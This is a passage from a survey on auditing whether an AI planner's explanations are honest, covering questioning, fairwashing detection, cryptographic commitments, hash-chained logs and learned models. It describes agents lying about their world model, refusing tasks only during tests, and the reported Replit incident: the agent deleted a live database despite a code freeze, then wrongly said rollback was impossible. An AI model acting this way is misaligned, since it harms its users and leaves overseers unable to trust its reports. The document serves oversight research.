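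Verma and colleagues proved that their questioning always ends and that every model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's. They assumed that the user's predicates are enough to describe the agent's actions in STRIPS style and that every answer is correct.

The recovered model contains preconditions and effects, but no costs, goal or starting state. The checker can use it to settle a claim such as "going through door d requires a key", by describing a robot without a key and asking what would happen. This doesn't work for whether p1 is blocked today, because the checker decides what is clear at the start of each query. To find out, the checker has to ask the robot to start from the situation as the robot currently understands it. If the checker then submits a plan with no steps, the answer lists every fact the robot takes to be true.

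### Agents that have changed

A software update or a damaged sensor can make a recovered model out of date. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) extends the method to agents that have changed since they were last assessed. In the paper's example, a planetary rover could collect rock samples with a half-charged battery, but after an update it needs a full one. Mission planners who didn't know this would keep giving it jobs it couldn't finish.

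The new program compares the old model with a short record of recent behaviour, marks the entries that may have changed, and questions the agent only about those. When half the entries had changed, it needed an average of 6.5 questions for Gripper and 61 for Rovers, the planetary exploration domain. The original program needed 15 and 316 to reach the same accuracy.

Lost abilities are especially hard to detect because a robot that can no longer do something may do something else instead. Nayyar and colleagues therefore look for plans that are longer than necessary under the old model. The user questioned the detour for the same reason. This method works only if the agent plans optimally, since an agent that doesn't may produce a long plan even when it has lost no abilities.

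The program asks fewer questions but is less accurate, because it asks about an entry only when the recorded behaviour conflicts with the old model, and so can miss changes. When more than half the entries had changed, its models were at least 70% accurate in five of the six test domains. A checker who suspects a lie would do better to start without the old model.

### The bouncer problem

These methods all assume that the agent answers honestly. Suppose a robot denies that door d exists and answers every query accordingly. Its answers would agree with one another, and the checker would produce an accurate description of a model the robot doesn't use.

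*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) studies dishonest explanations from classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse the loan". It compares a dishonest classifier to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives a harmless reason, such as their white shoes. Someone turned away can check that they are wearing white shoes, but not whether the bouncer refuses everyone who wears them.

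Le Merrer and Trédan divide the features of a case into legitimate ones and ones the provider wants to hide. A classifier is innocent if changing the hidden features never changes its decision. They prove that it is impossible to tell from a single decision and its explanation whether a classifier is innocent. Every innocent rule has an innocent opposite that gives the other answer in every case, so exactly half of all innocent rules fit any given decision. The provider can base its explanation on one of these.

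Questioning the agent about more than one case can expose a lie as an inconsistency. An incoherent pair is two cases with the same legitimate features but different decisions, such as two people in identical clothes, only one of whom gets into a club. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that such a pair exists if and only if the decisions depend on the hidden features. However, finding one may require trying every possible case.

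To see how hard the search is in practice, they used German Credit, a public dataset that describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features. They treated four features as hidden and trained 30 small neural networks to predict which customers were a credit risk. They then changed the hidden features and counted how often the prediction flipped. Setting one hidden feature to a random value flipped 8.09% of predictions. Random values can produce implausible customers, so the researchers also tried values from other real customers:

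| Hidden features changed | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% |
| Age | 1.40% |
| Employment | 1.86% |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% |
| All four | 4.25% |

If each test has a probability q of finding an incoherent pair, n independent tests find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Le Merrer and Trédan report that 99% confidence takes 160 tests if the user changes all four features, and 2,555 if the user changes only sex and personal status. By this formula, those numbers of tests give 99.9% confidence, and 99% takes about 107 and 1,704. A single loan applicant is unlikely to manage even the lower numbers, and a provider can block anyone who sends too many queries.

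### What carries over to planners

A user who sees one plan and one explanation, and has no other access to M_A, still can't rule out a lie, because the persuasion process that Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe can produce a false model in which the plan is optimal.

The guarantee that an inconsistency exists is harder to extend to planners, because it requires the agent to make the same decision whenever the relevant facts are the same. A planner can choose either of two equally short routes, so a robot that takes different routes on different days may be honest both times. M_A also changes as the robot explores. Conversely, a false explanation may fit everything the robot does. If users only send the robot from E to P, it will take the detour every time, just as it would if door d didn't exist.

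Honest explanations can also differ between users. In model reconciliation, a user who already knows that p1 is blocked is told only about p2. But two honest explanations can't contradict each other while M_A stays the same, because both must pass the truth test. If the robot adds an item to one user's model and removes the same item from another's, at least one of the explanations is false.

The percentages from the credit experiment don't carry over to a planner, since they depend on how heavily those networks relied on the hidden features. A checker may also find it easier to choose good questions for a planner, because an explanation that corrects the user's model has consequences for other tasks, and the checker can work out which task would test it.

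### Testing the claim about door d

A validator with access to M_A would catch the lie about door d by running the plan E-C. Without M_A, the checker can ask the robot about the same plan, "Starting from where you are now, what would happen if you moved to C through d?" If the robot answers honestly from M_A, it will say "one step, ending at C", which exposes the lie.

Plan-outcome queries can also help with the other misleading explanations:

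| Case | Plan to ask about | Honest answer from M_A | How the checker knows to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| False (door d) | E-C through d | One step, at C | The explanation mentions the door |
| Selective (collapsed wall) | E-U-P through the gap | Two steps, at P | The checker has to think of the gap |
| Silent side effect (alarm) | E-U-F-P | Three steps, at P, alarm on | This is the robot's own plan |

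The user learns about the alarm even if nobody suspects it, because the answer includes all the facts that hold at the end of the plan. But if the user's vocabulary has no predicate for alarms, the answer will leave the alarm out.

None of these questions works if the program that gives the explanation also controls the answers. It can reply that the robot would take no steps and stay at E, which fits the lie. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for audits of online platforms. If auditors can query a platform only through an interface it controls, the platform can give them answers that meet the legal standard while treating its users differently, and more queries won't reveal this. The paper cites the 2024 European elections, when data from TikTok's official interface did not match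 what the public saw. Outsiders noticed only because they could compare the two.

Comparing two sources can expose deception even if they don't match perfectly. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated a platform that hid a bias against women. The second source did not record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries to compare the sources, it detected the deception 70% of the time. With about 340 comparisons, it was almost certain to detect it. The auditor needs an independent estimate of how many mismatches to expect from an honest platform, because a dishonest one could supply a figure high enough to hide its deception.

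An independently built simulator wouldn't work as a second source for the robot because, like the original blueprint, it wouldn't contain M_A. The checker needs answers that come from M_A but that the explaining program can't alter. It could get them by querying the planner's own look-ahead function directly, on a computer that the explaining program can't reach.

The checker can also test the explanation by giving the robot a task in corridor C. If the robot goes through door d, its explanation was false. If it keeps lying and reports that it can't get there, the test doesn't expose the lie, but the robot gives up a job it could have done. Each further refusal means another lost job and another reason for someone to check the door. An agent that can tell when it is being tested might refuse only during tests, so the task should look like ordinary work.

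Such a test might trap the robot, because the corridor in M_A has no usable way out. The checker could ask the robot only to plan the trip, but a robot can fake a plan more easily than a trip.

### Random, targeted and pooled questions

Random questioning took hundreds of tests in the credit experiment, but one targeted question is enough for door d because the explanation shows what to ask. *XAudit* (2022) finds a similar benefit for classifiers. In its experiments, explanations greatly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, although the worst-case theoretical benefit varied widely between types of explanation. The paper leaves open what happens when the explanations are wrong. A false explanation might lead the auditor to ask about the wrong things.

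Many users can also pool the answers they receive. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data this takes for classifiers. In their framework, each explanation gives a simple rule and the range of cases it covers, such as "we refuse applicants like you whose income is below this level". The auditor collects decisions and explanations from many people and checks whether each rule matches the decisions the classifier made for other people in that range.

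The amount of data an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of cases that the narrowest explanation covers. If an explanation applies to one case in a million, the auditor will need about a million cases before another one is likely to fall in its region. Explanations of complex classifiers can be far narrower. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with d features in which a linear rule must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of all cases. With 20 features, that limit is less than one case in a billion.

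They conclude that users without access to the model can never guarantee that such explanations are trustworthy, even by working together. Passing the audit isn't enough either, because a rule can match the decisions and still mislead people in another way.

The claim that door d doesn't exist is much easier to test by pooling users' experiences, because it applies to every task in the building. If one user hears it and another has watched the robot go through the door, they can find the contradiction by comparing what they know. If the robot had said that the door was jammed for two minutes that morning, other users' experiences probably wouldn't help. Developers who want people to be able to check their robots' explanations could therefore favour reasons that apply to many tasks.

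### Detecting explanations designed to look innocent

Fairwashing means explaining an unfair system with a fairer model that makes mostly the same decisions. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the problem and showed that building such models is feasible, but left detection to later work.

Efforts to expose false explanations have had mixed results. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a deceptive explanation can also fit decisions about people outside the original group, and that the deception can transfer from one system to another. An explanation may therefore be dishonest even if it keeps predicting new decisions correctly.

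Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022), in *Washing the Unwashable*, had more success by comparing how closely an explanation matches the system's decisions for different groups of people. The match varied much more between groups for deceptive explanations than for honest ones, and they report that their detector also withstood an opponent who knew how it worked.

A checker could try the same comparison on a planner by grouping tasks instead of people. A model without door d correctly predicts that the robot will take the detour to the pool, but wrongly predicts that it can't reach the corridor. An honest but simplified explanation might also fit some tasks better than others, so the checker would first need to know how much variation to expect from honest explanations.

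### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Le Merrer and Trédan suggested that cryptography might make explanations provable. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system that does this for classifiers whose owners want to keep them secret. It works in two stages:

1. Before anyone asks for a decision, the company publishes a commitment, a code computed from its model. The code doesn't reveal the model, but the company can't later substitute a different model that matches it.
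2. With each decision, the company sends an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the explanation came from the committed model by an agreed method, without revealing anything more about the model.

The agreed method is a version of LIME, which makes many small changes to a customer's data, records the model's decisions and fits a simple rule to them. A company could choose changes that produce a convenient rule, so the company and the customer each contribute part of the random number that determines the changes.

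In tests with standard LIME on tiny neural networks (two layers of 16 units each), the company needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. The proof prevents a company from explaining its decisions with a model other than the one that made them, as the dishonest provider does in the bouncer problem. But Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company can still train the committed model to produce harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions.

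ExpProof does not cover planners, but a developer could use the same idea to keep M_A secret and still prove that a model update passes the truth test. Such a proof should take much less computation than one for LIME, because the truth test consists only of lookups. The robot would have to make a new commitment whenever its map changed.

If the robot had committed to M_A, it could not then prove that door d doesn't exist. But it could if it had committed to a file without the door and planned its route with a different file.

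## What records let someone check an explanation afterwards?

An auditor needs records from the time to find out which file the planner used, because a commitment doesn't show this. The auditor also needs them to repeat any of the earlier checks once the robot has left the building.

### What the record has to contain

The records needed depend on the check. For example, the truth test needs M_A and the explanation, while a validator needs M_A and the plan. The table lists each record with a false claim that an auditor might be unable to refute without it.

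| Item in the record | False claim that could go undetected without it |
|---|---|
| Exact domain model and its version | "Going through door d requires a key" |
| Starting state as sensed | "I had seen rubble in p1 before I planned" |
| Goal | "I only had to reach the pool" |
| Planner version and settings | "I avoided the corridor because of the rubble" |
| Plan | "I meant to go through the fan room from the start" |
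| Certificate, if the planner wrote one | "I had proved that no route was shorter before I left" |
| Explanation as given | "I never told you there was no door" |
| The agent's version of M_U | "I left out the collapsed wall because I thought you knew about it" |
| What happened during execution | "The alarm was already on when I got there" |

The starting state should include the source and time of each fact, because the PDDL file alone can't show whether the robot saw rubble in p1 or never looked.

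The agent's version of M_U is easy to overlook because the truth test doesn't use it. In the selective case, the robot could excuse its silence about the collapsed wall by claiming it thought the user already knew. That excuse is false if the logged version of M_U doesn't contain the gap from U to P.

### Fixing the model in advance

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, and the function's design makes it infeasible to find two files with the same one. A robot can use this to commit to M_A:

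1. Just before the planner runs, a logging program copies the exact file that the planner is about to read, including the starting state and the goal.
2. It adds a long random number to the copy and computes the hash of the result.
3. It sends the hash to an outside auditor, along with a serial number for this planning run. The auditor records when it arrived.
4. The robot plans and explains its plan.
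5. If someone disputes the explanation, the developer gives the auditor the file and the random number. The auditor recomputes the hash and compares it with the one from step 3.

The random number keeps the model secret in the meantime. Suppose the auditor knows everything about M_A except which of the six ways are clear. That leaves only 64 possible files, so without the random number the auditor could hash each one and see which matches.

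The serial number also prevents a developer from depositing two hashes for the same planning run, one for a file with door d and one for a file without it, and later revealing whichever file suits the explanation. Each run gets only one hash, so the auditor would notice the extra deposit.

The auditor also needs the exact file, because an extra space changes the hash even though it makes no difference to the planner.

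### Making later edits visible

The rest of the record builds up as the robot works. A hash chain protects it by including the previous hash in each new one. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the log entries and H is the hash function, then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ),

with some fixed value for h₀. Suppose the first four entries are a camera reading of door d, the hash of M_A, the plan and the explanation. If someone later changes the camera reading, h₁ changes, and so do h₂, h₃ and h₄. An auditor who already holds h₄ can see that the log is no longer the original.

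A hash chain doesn't protect an auditor who holds none of its hashes, because anyone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute every hash after it. They can also delete the latest entries, and the rest will still form a valid chain. The logger therefore has to send out its latest hash at regular intervals. If it does so every minute, nobody can secretly change entries more than about a minute old.

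An intact chain shows that the entries haven't changed since the logger sent out the hash, but they could have been false from the start. If the program that explains the plan also writes the log, it can add a false entry such as "no door seen at E" or leave the door out. If the camera software writes to the log directly, the explaining program can't do either. Recording readings at fixed times also makes gaps easier to spot.

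### Running the planner again

Replay means giving the logged planner the logged model and checking whether it produces the logged plan. In the selective case, an optimal planner would return E-U-P, but the logged plan includes the detour. The auditor therefore knows that something besides M_A may have influenced the route, such as an operator's wish to have the fan room inspected.

However, a replay can also fail when the robot's explanation was accurate. Some planners break ties at random, so the log has to include the seed, the number that determines the random choices. Others keep improving their plan until time runs out. A robot that had one second to plan might have found only the detour, while the auditor's faster computer finds E-U-P in the same second. The planner should therefore log how many states it explored, so that the auditor can stop the replay at the same point. Planners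 that use several processor cores may still explore states in a different order each time.

Even when an exact replay fails, a validator can check the logged plan, and a logged certificate can prove that it was optimal.

The domain model alone may not be enough for a replay. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes MrSPOCK, a planner for the European spacecraft Mars Express. Maintenance periods must be between two and five orbits apart. The solver's code enforces this rule, which is missing from the domain model. The solver then improves the plan with a genetic algorithm, which usually relies on random variation. An auditor who ran a different solver on the same model could get a plan that breaks the rule, and might wrongly conclude that the original plan was needlessly long.

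Replay can also test whether the stated reason made a difference. The auditor marks p1 as clear in a copy of the starting state and runs the planner again. If the rubble was the reason for the detour, the new plan should be E-C-P. If the log includes a standing instruction to keep out of the corridor, the planner will still choose the detour, so the rubble was not the deciding reason. But if the robot had such an instruction and the log omits it, the replay will return E-C-P and the auditor will wrongly accept the rubble as the deciding reason.

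A replay can succeed even if the planner did not use the logged model. If the robot planned with M_A but committed to a file without door d, the replay would still return the robot's plan, E-U-F-P. The logging program should therefore copy the file when the planner reads it, rather than accept a copy from the explaining program.

### Comparing the log with the world

The auditor can also use the sensor log to catch the substitution. The robot starts in the engine room, so its camera may have recorded door d before it set off. If it did, the auditor can compare that recording with the logged model and the explanation.

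| Camera log from E | Logged model | What the robot told the user | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door d is open | Contains door d | "Door d does not exist" | The explanation is false of the model |
| Door d is open | Lacks door d | "Door d does not exist" | The explanation matches the model, but the model is wrong |
| Door d never in view | Lacks door d | "Door d does not exist" | The explanation matches the model, and the log can't show whether the model is right |

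In the second row, the program that turns images into facts may have failed to recognise a door that the camera captured. A substituted model file would look the same, so the auditor should also compare the logged model with the ones from other planning runs. If the robot planned a trip through door d an hour earlier and nothing in the log explains why the door has since disappeared from the model, the file is suspicious. Logging both each image and the facts that the robot derived from it would show where the door was lost.

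Execution monitoring makes the same kind of comparison throughout the plan. The monitor starts from the logged state, applies each action's effects to predict the next state, and compares the prediction with the sensor readings. If M_A predicts that the robot will be in the pump room after its first move but the sensors still show it in the engine room, either the model is wrong or the move failed. The auditor can start investigating at the first mismatch.

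The predictions are also evidence of what the robot expected. In the silent side effect case, M_A predicts that the alarm will go off when the robot enters the fan room, so the robot can't truthfully say later that the alarm surprised it. If M_A had not predicted the alarm but the sensors had recorded one, the robot would have been silent because it didn't know the alarm would go off.

Monitoring only tests the parts of M_A that the plan uses. The detour never goes near p1 or p2, so the trip could match the prediction exactly even if a crew had cleared both passages. To check the claim that rubble blocks them, the auditor needs the readings from when the robot last saw the rubble, which may have been on an earlier trip.

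### Black boxes for robots

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously record their sensor data and internal status. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that investigators will especially need the internal states that led up to a decision. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the researchers have since built and tested such recorders on two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

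In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. Each record can contain sensor readings, camera images, the robot's commanded and actual movements, the user's commands, the robot's replies, and a decision with its reason. In one example, a wheeled robot turns left and gives the reason "obstacle detected". The same record contains readings from eight infrared sensors, two of which differ from the rest, so an investigator can check whether the readings support the reason.

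The draft would need changes before an auditor could use it to check a planner's explanation:

- **Optional contents.** The decision, its reason and all the sensor readings are optional. No field is specifically for the domain model or the plan, although manufacturers can define their own fields and could use one for the hash of M_A.
- **Limited memory.** When the recorder is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensors every two seconds. At that rate, a recorder with room for 400 records would cover about 13 minutes, and the robot's last sight of the rubble could easily be older than that.
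- **Weak protection against editing.** Each record has a checksum, a code for detecting errors, but it comes from a non-cryptographic hash function. It can reveal accidental damage, but someone who edits a record can compute a new checksum.

Separate checksums also don't protect the order of the records. In the draft's example, a command marked 08:40:27 comes after a record marked 08:40:38, presumably because of a typing error. Both records could have correct checksums, but a hash chain would show whether they were originally written in that order.

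Winfield and colleagues suggest that the recorder could help the robot answer "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge that this would break the one-way rule. It would also make the explanation less independent of the evidence, because a robot that can read its own log can fit its explanation to the entries, even though it still can't change them.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard for transparent autonomous systems, sets separate transparency levels for users, accident investigators and other groups. A robot can therefore rate well for explaining itself to users and badly for the records it leaves for investigators.

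Records from before a mission can also help an auditor check an explanation. Engineers checked domain models for NASA's Remote Agent, software that controlled a spacecraft for a short time in 1999, including the model its planner used. Cesta and colleagues report that the engineers used model checking, which explores a system's possible behaviours to find ones that break a rule. The results are evidence about the model itself, which a log of one trip can't provide. They may no longer apply if an engineer later changes the model, so the auditor has to confirm that the checked model and the one in use have the same hash.

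### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Providers must also give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended Act, sets out these duties.

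The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, a log could meet the general logging duty without containing the domain model, the plan or the explanation. Technical standards may eventually fill this gap. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 would link log entries to the system's design decisions and data flows, according to VDE, a German engineering association. Neither this standard nor its European counterpart was final in June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

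The 2026 amendment, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The amendment also removed machinery, which includes many robots, from the products to which the logging duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

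The Machinery Regulation, also on EUR-Lex, requires certain machines with self-evolving behaviour to be able to record data about safety-related decisions, which must then be kept for a year. A log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. Both records are only for showing authorities that the machine complies. Where relevant, the machine must also tell its operators "what it is going to do and why". The recording rules don't mention these explanations, which an auditor would most need to check, so a manufacturer could comply without keeping them.

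### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software company SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform. The agent deleted the live database despite an instruction to make no changes. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, the agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. But the rollback worked. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was only a demo, but that the agent deleted real data and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

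The successful rollback proves that the agent's claim was false, but it does not show why the agent made it. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks, which supports the view that it made an honest error. An auditor would need a record of the information available to the agent when it answered.

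The agent's own records would not be enough to check its explanation. Analytics India Magazine reported that "the AI's own logs" confirmed that the deletion was irreversible, but it turned out to be reversible. An agent that has no information about a backup can make the same mistake in its log as in its answer.

Published accounts also differ on whether the agent admitted the deletion. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* says the agent denied it, while Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes a confession it gave "when pushed". Both could be right about different moments, and a complete, timestamped conversation log would show which came first.

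Recovering the data could have destroyed part of that evidence. According to documentation quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, a rollback also covers "AI conversation context". Lemkin had posted screenshots of the conversation, but an auditor shouldn't have to depend on a user doing that. The log has to be stored where neither the agent nor a rollback can change it.

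## Why do these checks break down when the model is learned?

Most of the checks described so far need a domain model with a separate entry for each fact and action. The Replit agent ran on a language model, a neural network that stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and no single number stands for a fact such as "a backup exists". Even with a complete log of the agent's work, an auditor could not have looked up what the agent took to be true about backups.

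People use the term "world model" for anything from a learned simulator to a network that also chooses actions, as Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out. For checking explanations, it helps to separate three kinds of learned agent:

- A language model reads a description of the task and writes a PDDL file. An ordinary planner then plans from the file.
- A neural network takes a situation and an action and predicts what happens next. The agent plans by trying out actions in the network.
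- A policy maps each situation directly to an action, without a separate model of the task.

Each check fails at a different step for each kind of agent:

| Check | PDDL from a language model | Neural predictive model | Policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth test | Works, but the file may misdescribe the task | There are no entries to look up | There is no model to compare with |
| Plan validation | Works, but only relative to the file | Any predicted step may be wrong | There is no plan to step through |
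| Optimality proof | Works, but may be about the wrong task | There are no written actions to go through | There are no costs or effects to reason from |
| Questioning | Works if the answers come from the file | Answers contain prediction errors | It can show what the agent would do, but not what would happen |
| Replay | Works if the log contains the file | Works if the log contains the exact network | It repeats the action without giving a reason |

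### When a language model writes the PDDL

A PDDL file is readable no matter who or what wrote it, so a checker can still run every test. The weak point is the translation from the user's words into PDDL.

Suppose the user asks the robot to reach the pool without setting off the alarm in the fan room. The language model writes the goal as "robot at P" and leaves out the alarm. The robot then takes the detour through the fan room and explains that p1 and p2 are blocked. Its corrections pass the truth test, VAL accepts the plan, and a certificate proves that the plan is optimal. But the plan violates the user's instruction. With the right goal, the planner would have reported that the task has no solution, because every open route goes through the fan room.

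*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) is a benchmark for translations of this kind. It gives a language model the PDDL actions and an English description of a task about stacking blocks, carrying balls or painting floor tiles, and the language model must write the objects, the starting state and the goal. Many different files can describe the same task, so the scoring program turns the language model's file and a reference file into graphs of objects and facts. It adds any facts that must be true whenever the goal holds, then checks whether the objects can be matched so that the two graphs are identical.

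GPT-4o's files had correct syntax 96.1% of the time, and a planner could solve 94.4% of them, but only 24.8% described the right task. A validator would therefore have accepted plans for many incorrect files. Some of the errors were technical, as language models often added object types that the supplied domain did not use, probably because other published versions of the same domain do.

Those figures are now out of date, although *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) still cites them as evidence that writing specifications is the bottleneck in making agents safe. More recent results come from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa et al., 2026) and *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos et al., 2026). Both papers tested samples from Planetarium and let the language model try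 to repair its file. The scores below are for prompts without a worked example.

| Language model | Tested by | Problems | Correct at first | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zuo and colleagues | Full test set | 24.8% | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Rosa and colleagues | 60 | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Vaccarino and colleagues | 300 | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Rosa and colleagues | 59 | 93.2% | 93.2% |
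| Opus 4.7 | Rosa and colleagues | 60 | 96.7% | 100% |

Sonnet's score understates its performance because the English description contradicted the benchmark's answer in 58 of the 300 problems, which limited the highest possible score to 80.7%. Sonnet solved 239 of the other 242 at the first attempt. The smaller sample presumably contained no faulty descriptions, since Opus matched every answer.

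The best language models have almost solved Planetarium, but it covers only three simple domains and supplies the actions. Rosa and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on tasks with durations and numerical quantities. Between 93% and 100% of the final files passed every check that didn't need the reference answer, including VAL, but only 7–25% matched the reference. A file can differ from the reference and still be faithful to the description, so the true error rate is unknown.

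### Why feedback from a planner misses some errors

Several 2026 systems send error messages from a planner or validator back to the language model. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery task in which the file omits the road between two places. The truck can't move, so the planner finds no plan, and its report helps the language model restore the road. With the full method, the planner could solve 80.7% of a small Llama model's readable files, up from 9.7%. Nearly all of this gain came from extra training rather than the feedback.

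An invented road is harder to notice than a missing one because it makes the task easier instead of impossible. If a language model adds a nonexistent gap between the pump room and the pool, the planner returns a two-move plan and reports no error. Vaccarino and colleagues found that all 187 wrong Planetarium files from two Anthropic models ran without an error, although 116 of those came from the faulty descriptions.

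Rewarding a language model for solvable files could encourage it to invent details. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) presents a training method that counts a file as successful if a planner can solve it. When the real task has no solution, such as reaching the pool without setting off the alarm, only a file that misdescribes the task can count as successful.

Textual similarity to a correct file is also an unreliable sign that a generated file works. In the tests reported in *Agent2World* (2025), the simplest method produced the files most similar to the reference texts, but fewer than half of those files could run.

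Asking a language model to review the file is also unreliable. Rosa and colleagues compared such reviews with their own judgement of 24 files. The reviewer accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones, so it agreed with them on only 13. When Vaccarino and colleagues tested self-review on Planetarium, it corrected 159 wrong files but broke 254 correct ones. Their system, DRAGO, corrected 104 and broke 12. DRAGO uses fixed rules, such as comparing the number of objects in the description with the number in the file, and keeps a repair only if it reduces the faults that the rules detect. But DRAGO may find nothing wrong with a file that omits a condition and still has a solution, as in the alarm example.

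*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tests the plan instead of the file. The system writes both the actions and the problem, and the resulting plan has to work in a separate simulator. It succeeded on 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with at most 45.3% for earlier methods of writing PDDL and 74.5% for language models that wrote plans directly. Laule and colleagues don't claim that the files are equivalent to the originals, which limits what the result shows about explanations. The detour could work in a simulator even if the file were wrong about p1 and p2, which the robot never visits but which its explanation is about.

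### When a neural network predicts what happens next

A neural predictive model has no Γ(M_A), the list of parameters that the truth test searches. Someone first has to extract statements from the network in words that the user understands. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) describes this as projecting the agent's model into an interpretable one that preserves important properties, such as which decision is best. The truth test then compares the explanation with this projection, which may differ from the network.

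Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a partial projection for two video games, Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban. It explains why a user's foil fails:

1. People list concepts that they would use to describe the game, such as "skull on the left".
2. For each concept, engineers train a classifier to report whether the concept is present in a given situation.
3. The agent's own model shows which action in the foil fails. Every concept that is absent at that point is a possible missing precondition.
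4. The program samples situations in which the same action works. It rejects any concept that is absent from one of them.

In the building, "p1 is clear" would survive the last step, because the robot never gets through p1 otherwise. If no concept survives, the program reports that the vocabulary is incomplete. But a wrong concept can also survive. Suppose the vocabulary includes "lights on in the corridor" but not "p1 is clear". If the lights happened to be on in every sampled situation where the robot got through, the program could wrongly give the lights as the explanation.

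The classifiers are another source of error. They were between 99.3% and 99.7% accurate on average, but small errors add up across concepts. One version of Sokoban used 32 concepts, with an average accuracy of 99.34%. If the errors were independent, the classifiers would get all 32 right in only about 81% of situations.

The method therefore gives each explanation a probability instead of a pass or a fail. If a concept is present in half of all situations, finding it in ten situations where the action works is strong evidence that the action needs it. If the concept is present almost everywhere, the same ten observations are very weak evidence. In one test on Montezuma's Revenge, the correct explanation had a probability of only 0.511 because its concept was present almost everywhere. The program still chose it because about 100 samples had ruled out every other concept.

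A low probability would not justify accusing a robot of lying about door d. The explanation might be false, but the door classifier could also be wrong, or the network could have mispredicted the door's state. Even if the classifier is right, it shows only that the network contains information about the door, not that the agent used it.

### When a model predicts only value

Some networks don't need to represent the door. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, plans with a network learned from experience. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses this training as trying to match rewards and values, where the value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. The network doesn't have to predict the next picture of the board or screen.

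Suppose the robot gets 1 point for reaching the pool and 0 for failing. Trying to go through door d scores 0 if p1 and p2 are blocked, and also scores 0 if the door doesn't exist. A network trained only to predict the score can therefore treat the two buildings as the same. If it does, the robot's true explanation and its lie about the door fit the network equally well, and even a perfect classifier couldn't tell from the network which one is true.

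Training on more varied tasks reduces this problem. If the robot also had errands in the corridor, the score would depend on whether the door exists, so the network would have to distinguish the two buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general result that requiring a model to give the right values for more policies and more ways of scoring them rules out more models, until only the true one is left. Real training covers far fewer policies and scoring methods than that would take.

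A user's foil is a particularly hard test for such a network. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model evaluates unfamiliar policies poorly. MuZero can still plan with this model because its search favours actions that its policy already prefers, for which the model is more accurate. A foil moves the search away from those actions, so if the network predicts that the user's route would fail, that prediction may be among its least reliable.

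### How small errors add up

In PDDL, each step of a plan follows exactly from the one before, but a neural model can get any step wrong. If the network predicts each step correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, it predicts a whole n-step plan correctly with probability pⁿ.

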